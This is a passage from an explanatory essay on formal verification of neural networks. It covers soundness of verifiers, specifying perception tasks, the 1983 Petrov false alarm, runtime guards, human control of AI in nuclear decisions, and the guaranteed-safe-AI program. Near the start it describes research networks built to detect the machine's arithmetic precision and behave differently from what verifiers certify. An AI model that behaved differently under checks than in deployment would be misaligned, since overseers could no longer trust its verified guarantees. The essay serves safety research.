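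Later verifiers still have this problem. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect the precision and order of calculations on the machine running them and change their behavior accordingly. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable. Some of these verifiers account for rounding in their own calculations, but their guarantees still apply to the network as computed in exact arithmetic, and the deployed network may give different outputs. Szász and colleagues argue that a guarantee for the deployed network is significantly harder to compute.

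The competition now applies stricter rules to counterexamples. The organizers run each one with a fixed version of the same software, and the input must satisfy the stated limits exactly. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that results very close to a boundary may still depend on the details of the calculation. The rules also don't check claims that a property holds.

One remedy is to widen every bound to include every possible rounding error. PyRAT's developers say that it handles floating-point rounding soundly on ordinary processors, and *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) uses limits on how quickly a network's output can change to address the same problem. Jia and Rinard point out that such guarantees depend on how the deployed network does its calculations, so changing to faster software or a less precise chip can invalidate them. Verifying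 a slightly larger region gives no guarantee, because nobody has shown how much larger it must be.

Another remedy is to eliminate rounding errors. If the values entering a layer are multiples of some number s₀ and the weights are multiples of s₁, the exact result is a multiple of s₀s₁. As long as the calculation is off by less than half that step, rounding to the nearest multiple recovers the exact result. The verifier and the deployed network then agree exactly, as the verifier and the arming controller do. The most extreme version is the *binarized* network, which restricts weights or the values between layers to −1 and 1.

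However, exact arithmetic does not make a network robust or easy to verify. The three traffic-sign networks in the 2026 competition are binarized, although two also contain some ordinary decimal parameters. No tool proved any of their 45 properties, and alpha-beta-CROWN found counterexamples to 36.

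## Perception and judgment: tasks without a written specification

A better verifier might prove some of the 45 traffic-sign properties, but none of them defines a traffic sign. Each requires only that the network's answer stay the same for images close to one photograph. To prove that a network recognizes traffic signs, or missiles, somebody would first have to define those objects in terms of the numbers the network receives. Nobody knows how to do this for most of the tasks people give to neural networks.

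### What a proof needs besides the network

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) lists three things a verifier needs: a model of the system, a model of its environment, and the property to prove. For the arming controller, these are the table of rules, any sequence of the five inputs, and the monitor's requirement. For a network that looks for missiles in satellite images, the model of the system is available because the network's parameters are stored in a file, but the model of the environment and the property to prove are missing.

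Engineers often verify a system against a model of its environment that allows more than can really happen, since a proof that covers the impossible cases also covers the possible ones. This causes no problems for the arming controller, which passes verification for every sequence of inputs. But an image network would have to be right about every arrangement of pixels, and most arrangements are noise with no right answer. Seshia and colleagues expect such permissive models to produce too many spurious error reports to be useful. They add that it may be impossible even to list the variables that matter for a car in rush-hour traffic.

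The property is even harder to specify. In *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, Seshia, Desai and colleagues ask what the specification would be for a module that distinguishes humans from other objects. They do not offer one, and they write that it is very hard, if not impossible, to specify a perceptual task that mimics human perception.

A trained network is in one sense a formula for "missile", since it turns pixels into an answer, but using it as its own specification would prove only that the network matches itself. A useful specification has to come from elsewhere, and people need an independent reason to accept it. A list of every possible image with its right answer would be enough, but nobody could write it. An infinitely fast verifier would not help, because it would still need the list to check the network against.

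The difficulty of writing a specification comes from the task, not from neural networks as such. Seshia and colleagues point out that researchers have trained networks to sort lists, a task whose complete specification fits in one sentence: the output contains the same items as the input, and no item is greater than the one after it. A network trained to sort might still be too large to check against that specification.

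### Labeled examples

Developers define perception tasks by example. They collect images, have people label them, and train the network until its answers mostly match the labels. The labels act as a rough specification, but only for the images in the collection. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) explains that the set of realistic inputs has no precise definition in most cases, so verifiers usually approximate it with small regions around the training examples. Some collections contain hundreds of millions of examples, too many to write even this approximation directly into a specification.

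No country has ever come under attack from nuclear missiles, so developers of attack-warning systems have no labeled examples of the case that matters most. They can use test launches, space launches and simulations, but somebody still has to judge how closely a real attack would resemble them.

*Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022) calls this approach "data-as-specification" and argues that its limits apply to every verifier that uses it, however good the verifier's method. The paper proposes using activation patterns inside the network instead. For the handwritten digit 7, researchers would record which ReLUs are nearly always active, and which are nearly always inactive, when the network processes training images of a 7. The specification requires the network to classify every input that produces this pattern as a 7.

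One such pattern can cover far more than a small region around one image, but it comes from the network whose correctness is in doubt. If a missile detector had learned to react to bright clouds, its pattern for "missile" would probably include bright clouds, and the proof would succeed despite this error.

### Robustly wrong

Local robustness became the standard requirement partly because researchers can state it without saying what the images show, a point that *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019) makes about the research of the time. The requirement doesn't mention missiles, so a network that outputs "no missile" for every image satisfies it everywhere, much as the dead controller satisfied "never arm". Verifiers usually also require the right output for the original image, which catches this network on images labeled "missile" but makes the check depend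 on labels again. A network that classifies a sunlit cloud as a missile may do the same for every slightly altered version of the image. It then satisfies local robustness there despite being wrong, and the check exposes the error only if somebody has already labeled that cloud.

Demanding robustness around every possible image doesn't work either. Suppose the answer must stay the same whenever each pixel changes by at most one step of brightness. We can turn an image with a missile into one without a missile in at most 255 rounds by moving each pixel one step closer to its final value each time. The answer cannot change in any round, so the network gives both images the same answer. The same argument applies to any two images, so only a network that gives every image the same answer can be robust everywhere. A useful network must therefore give different answers to some pair of nearly identical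 images.

Seshia and colleagues define robustness for all inputs as requiring only that close inputs produce "similar" outputs. A network that outputs a score can meet this requirement by changing the score gradually, but any decision based on the score still has to switch from one option to another at some score.

Verifiers can demand robustness only near selected images, and those images must not be close to ones with a different correct answer. Suppose a distant missile's exhaust brightens a single pixel of an infrared image. If a verifier proved that changing any one pixel of the image without the exhaust could never alter the answer "no missile", it would have proved that the network misses this missile. The same kind of proof would be welcome for a photograph of a dog, because one pixel doesn't affect whether it shows a dog. Conversely, shifting a photograph sideways by a few pixels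 can change almost every pixel value without changing what the photograph shows.

Seshia and colleagues agree that robustness is not enough by itself. They also note that some misclassifications matter much more than others, depending on what the rest of the system does with the answer.

### Why collision avoidance was different

Katz and colleagues could write useful properties for the ACAS Xu networks because each of the five inputs is already a distance, an angle or a speed, so "the intruder is far away" is a condition on one number. The developers also had something close to a complete specification, since they trained the networks to imitate a large table of advice calculated from a model of how aircraft move.

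Perception happens earlier, in the equipment that converts radar returns and radio signals into those five numbers. If that equipment reports an aircraft that isn't there, the network can satisfy every proved property and still produce an unnecessary turn advisory for the pilot.

### The false warning of September 1983

Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, the Soviet Union's satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty in a bunker near Moscow, had minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He correctly reported a false alarm. The accepted explanation is that a satellite's sensors had registered sunlight reflecting off high clouds as missile exhaust.

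Petrov gave several reasons in interviews years later. He expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles, he did not fully trust the new satellite system, and ground radar showed nothing. He also described his decision as partly a gut feeling. Much of this rests on his own memory, which may have made his reasoning tidier than it was at the time. Some of it could have been written as rules:

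| Part of the judgment | Possible rule | What the rule leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Five missiles are too few | Treat fewer than *N* launches as a false alarm | Whether an enemy might send fewer than *N* |
| Radar shows nothing | Confirm an attack only if radar also detects it | Whether enough time remains once radar can see over the horizon |
| The system is new | Require extra confirmation in its first years | Whether this particular warning is false |
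| The satellite has detected exhaust | None known at the time | Whether the bright spot is exhaust or sunlight |

The first three rules use counts, times and the outputs of other equipment. A small controller could apply them, and a model checker could verify the controller in every state. The rules could still be bad, because an enemy who learned the value of *N* could attack with one missile fewer, and an accidental launch might involve only one. The fourth row is the perception task, and the first rule depends on it because someone has to recognize the launches before counting them.

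After the event, engineers could write a rule about sunlight. The positions of the sun, the satellite and the clouds determine when a reflection can reach the sensor, so a program can calculate when to distrust the sensor. But nobody could write that rule until someone had thought of the hazard.

Petrov's judgment had no complete specification either. He later suggested that colleagues with purely military training might have passed the warning on. So the lack of a specification is not a reason to prefer people to networks. People can telephone the radar station, ask why the equipment reports such high confidence, and notice that an attack would make no sense. A network doesn't tire and can be consistent, and developers can test it on millions of recorded images, but copies of one network will all make the same mistake. Since neither comes with a proof of correctness, choosing between them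 requires evidence about how often each is wrong, and that evidence is scarce for events this rare.

### Conditions that a right answer must meet

One reply to the missing-specification argument is that a specification can be useful without being complete. *Deep Learning & Software Engineering* (2020) recommends that research on learned systems focus on *partial specifications*, which state conditions that any correct system must meet. Engineers already write partial specifications for ordinary software, because complete ones take a lot of work.

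Some of these conditions come from physics. *Verification of Non-Linear Specifications for Neural Networks* (2019) extends verification beyond the requirement that a network's answer stay the same. For example, a network predicting a pendulum's swing should not predict that the pendulum gains energy by itself. Other conditions come from the application. Seshia and colleagues give the example of a network that approves loans, which should approve an applicant if it approves another who earns less but is otherwise alike. A single decision cannot violate this requirement, so a verifier has to compare two, which it can do by treating two copies of the network as one larger network.

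These proofs exclude some mistakes, but a network that rejects every loan application also passes. For missile detection, even plausible conditions can be wrong. A designer might require that a brighter spot never lower the score for "missile", but reflected sunlight can be very bright, so the designer might want extreme brightness to lower the score. Adding conditions excludes more mistakes, but nobody can say when the list fully defines a missile.

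### Specifying the whole system

Another reply is to leave the network's task unspecified and describe what the whole machine should do. Seshia and colleagues use an emergency braking system, in which a network looks for obstacles in camera images and a controller applies the brakes. Their requirement is:

> G [car moving ⇒ distance to every object > Δ]

G means "at every moment", and Δ is the minimum safe distance. The formula does not include pixels or networks, and anyone could check whether the car had complied by measuring the distance. The equivalent for a warning system might be "never report an attack unless missiles are in flight", which is also easy to write.

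Proving the property requires a model of everything that happens between the missile and the report, including how exhaust, clouds and sunlight affect the sensor. The hard part is now modeling the environment rather than stating the property. Seshia and colleagues have derived constraints on a network's inputs from a requirement on the whole system, but they say these constraints only indicate where to look for counterexamples and are not a specification for the network.

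### From pixels to scenes

A model of the camera and the scene can supply part of what is missing. Let *s* describe a scene by the positions, sizes and speeds of the objects in it, let R be a program that renders the scene as an image, and let f be the network. A requirement about images then becomes one about geometry:

> For every scene *s* with a vehicle less than 40 meters ahead, f(R(*s*)) = "brake".

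*CAMUS* (Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues, 2019) proposes specifying perception tasks with the simulators that developers already have for training and testing. A proof would cover every scene the simulator could generate, not just those somebody has tested. The paper also provides a tool that translates networks into logical formulas. The verifier must reason about the simulator as well as the network, and a simulator with realistic light and weather is a large program.

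Writing the requirement this way can also show that it is impossible to meet. In a simple camera, an object of height *h* at distance *d* appears with a height proportional to *h*/*d*. A car 1.5 meters tall at 30 meters and a truck 3 meters tall at 60 meters therefore appear the same height, say 50 pixels. If the image is too coarse to show any other difference, the network receives the same numbers in both cases but should brake only for the car. Training cannot fix this, so the designers have to add a second sensor, change the requirement, or accept braking for the truck.

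The satellite operators had a similar problem in 1983 because reflections and launches looked alike to the sensor. Soviet engineers reportedly dealt with it by cross-checking with a second satellite in a different orbit. A scene model could have revealed the problem in advance, but only if it included sunlight reflecting off clouds. Otherwise, the network could have passed on every scene in the model and still failed that night.

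For known gaps of this kind, Seshia and colleagues suggest identifying assumptions sufficient for the proof that the system can check while it runs. If somebody has thought of the reflection, a warning system could continually calculate whether one is possible and display a notice when its guarantee no longer applies. Seshia and colleagues report that extracting such assumptions is feasible in simple cases but needs more research to become practical.

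### Specifications that refer to other networks

*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) takes the missing definition from another network. Suppose that f steers a car from camera images. Instead of describing the shapes, colors and positions of stop signs in logic, developers train a second network, g, to recognize them. The requirement is:

> For every image x, if g(x) = "stop sign", then f(x) = "decelerate".

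A verifier can check this formula by combining f and g into one larger network. The paper suggests that companies could share such *specification networks*, or that regulators could provide them as references.

The formula is precise, but it proves only that f agrees with g. If developers trained both on photographs taken in good weather, both may miss a sign covered in snow, and the proof will still succeed. The arming controller had the same problem when one engineer put a wrong belief about the code into both the design and the monitor. If the two networks disagree, someone has to look at the image to decide which is wrong. The image may also be meaningless noise that g classifies as a stop sign. A third network that recognizes realistic images could exclude such cases, but it would need a specification too.

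A shared reference would still have some value. If a regulator trained g independently and tested it heavily, agreement with g would be better evidence than the developer's own tests. The method gives developers a consistent standard, though nobody has proved that the standard is right.

### A guard around the network

Engineers can also leave the network unverified and limit what it can do. In the *Simplex architecture*, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, a complicated controller runs the machine as long as a simple, verified one could still take over safely. A small program checks this condition and switches controllers when necessary. *Runtime assurance* is the general name for such arrangements.

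For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, let *v* be its speed, *a* its greatest possible acceleration, *b* its braking rate, and *t* the time until the guard's next decision. The guard lets the network choose only if the distance *d* to the obstacle satisfies:

> d ≥ vt + ½at² + (v + at)²/2b

The first two terms give the farthest the car can travel before the next decision, and the last gives the distance it then needs to stop. At 20 meters per second, with a maximum acceleration of 3 meters per second squared, a braking rate of 5 meters per second squared, and ten decisions per second, the car could travel up to 2.0 meters and would then need 41.2 meters to stop. The guard brakes if the obstacle is closer than about 43.2 meters. By induction, the car always has room to stop, whatever the network outputs, just as the arming controller is safe for any source of inputs.

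The proof assumes that *d* is the actual distance. If *d* comes from a camera network that outputs 100 meters when the obstacle is 30 meters away, the guard lets the car accelerate and the car crashes. Radar would be a better source because it measures distance directly, which is an easier task to specify. Guards work well when simple equipment can measure the dangerous condition.

The arming controller is such a guard, and it has the same limit. A guard can limit what a network does, but it can't ensure that the information people act on is true. Suppose a network wrongly reports an attack, the President believes the report and orders a launch, and the crew enters the code. The controller then arms the weapon, as its specification permits.

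Some witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 raised this concern about conventional targeting. Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) quotes Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance: "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." She said that the person making the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge a system's recommendation. Her testimony did not measure how often people approve bad recommendations. Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* similarly warns that AI tools may distort the information and options leaders consider in a nuclear crisis.

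Under section 1638 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025, US policy is that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out presidential decisions on nuclear use (quoted in Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*). A Senate committee's draft for fiscal 2027, which is not yet law, would prohibit using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the draft would not ban AI from nuclear targeting. A President could comply with both provisions and still act on a false warning from a neural network.

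### The "guaranteed safe AI" program

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) is the most ambitious attempt to combine these replies. It proposes that developers of powerful AI systems provide a guarantee with three parts: a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world; a *safety specification*, which defines the acceptable effects; and a *verifier*, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be a limit on a probability, and checks can take place before deployment or at run time.

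The program extends the idea of specifying the whole system. For a warning system, developers might have to prove that the chance of a false report stays below some limit, given a model of launches, weather, sunlight and sensors, but they would not have to define "missile" in pixels. The guarantee would depend on the accuracy of that model.

Critics focus on the world model, arguing that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules from which a verifier could derive strong guarantees about the real world. Even with such rules, the proof would need accurate data about the present state of the world, which engineers rarely have. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds gives the example that researchers do not know what much of the RNA in the human body does. He says that some proposals would require something like a thousand years of progress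 in microbiology. He supports using AI to write verified software, but does not regard it as a substitute for other work on AI safety.

A world model can allow a range of outcomes instead of predicting everything, as the thermostat proof allowed the comparator to give any output within its margin. This works if the range is narrow. A model that had to allow for every effect an unfamiliar molecule might have on the body would probably rule out almost no outcomes, so the verifier could approve almost nothing.

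Supporters also expect AI to make theorem proving much easier, and they argue that more capable attackers will make unverified software more dangerous. Both seem likely, but easier proofs don't resolve the objection, which concerns the premises. Even if a program could prove any true theorem in a second, we would still not know what an unstudied piece of RNA does. The objection is much weaker for digital systems, whose rules are known because engineers wrote them. The research program is therefore most convincing for machines like the arming controller and least convincing for open-ended actions in the physical world, where its authors most want guarantees.

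### Specifications drafted by language models

Language models can also draft specifications by turning an English requirement into a formula within seconds, but somebody then has to check that the formula matches the requirement. The two can differ, as with the formula for Sandia's coffee maker that was true before anyone inserted a coin. One way to catch such errors is to test the formula on a deliberately faulty machine. If a machine that takes the coin and never brews satisfies the formula, the formula is too weak.

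Two benchmarks from 2025 make this kind of check systematic. VERINA contains 189 programming tasks in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. It compares each drafted specification with a reference that people have approved, largely by testing whether the draft accepts correct results and rejects incorrect ones. In the first published results, the best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, wrote specifications that passed both tests for about 51% of the tasks. CLEVER is stricter and requires a machine-checked proof that the draft is equivalent to a hidden specification written by a person, which the models seldom achieved.

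Language models have improved greatly since then, so the scores are probably out of date. But the checks work only because there is a reference to check against. Programming tasks have one, since people can say exactly what it means to sort a list. A model could draft a plausible definition of how a missile looks in infrared images, with limits on brightness, speed and shape, but people would have to compare the definition with labeled images to find out whether it was right.
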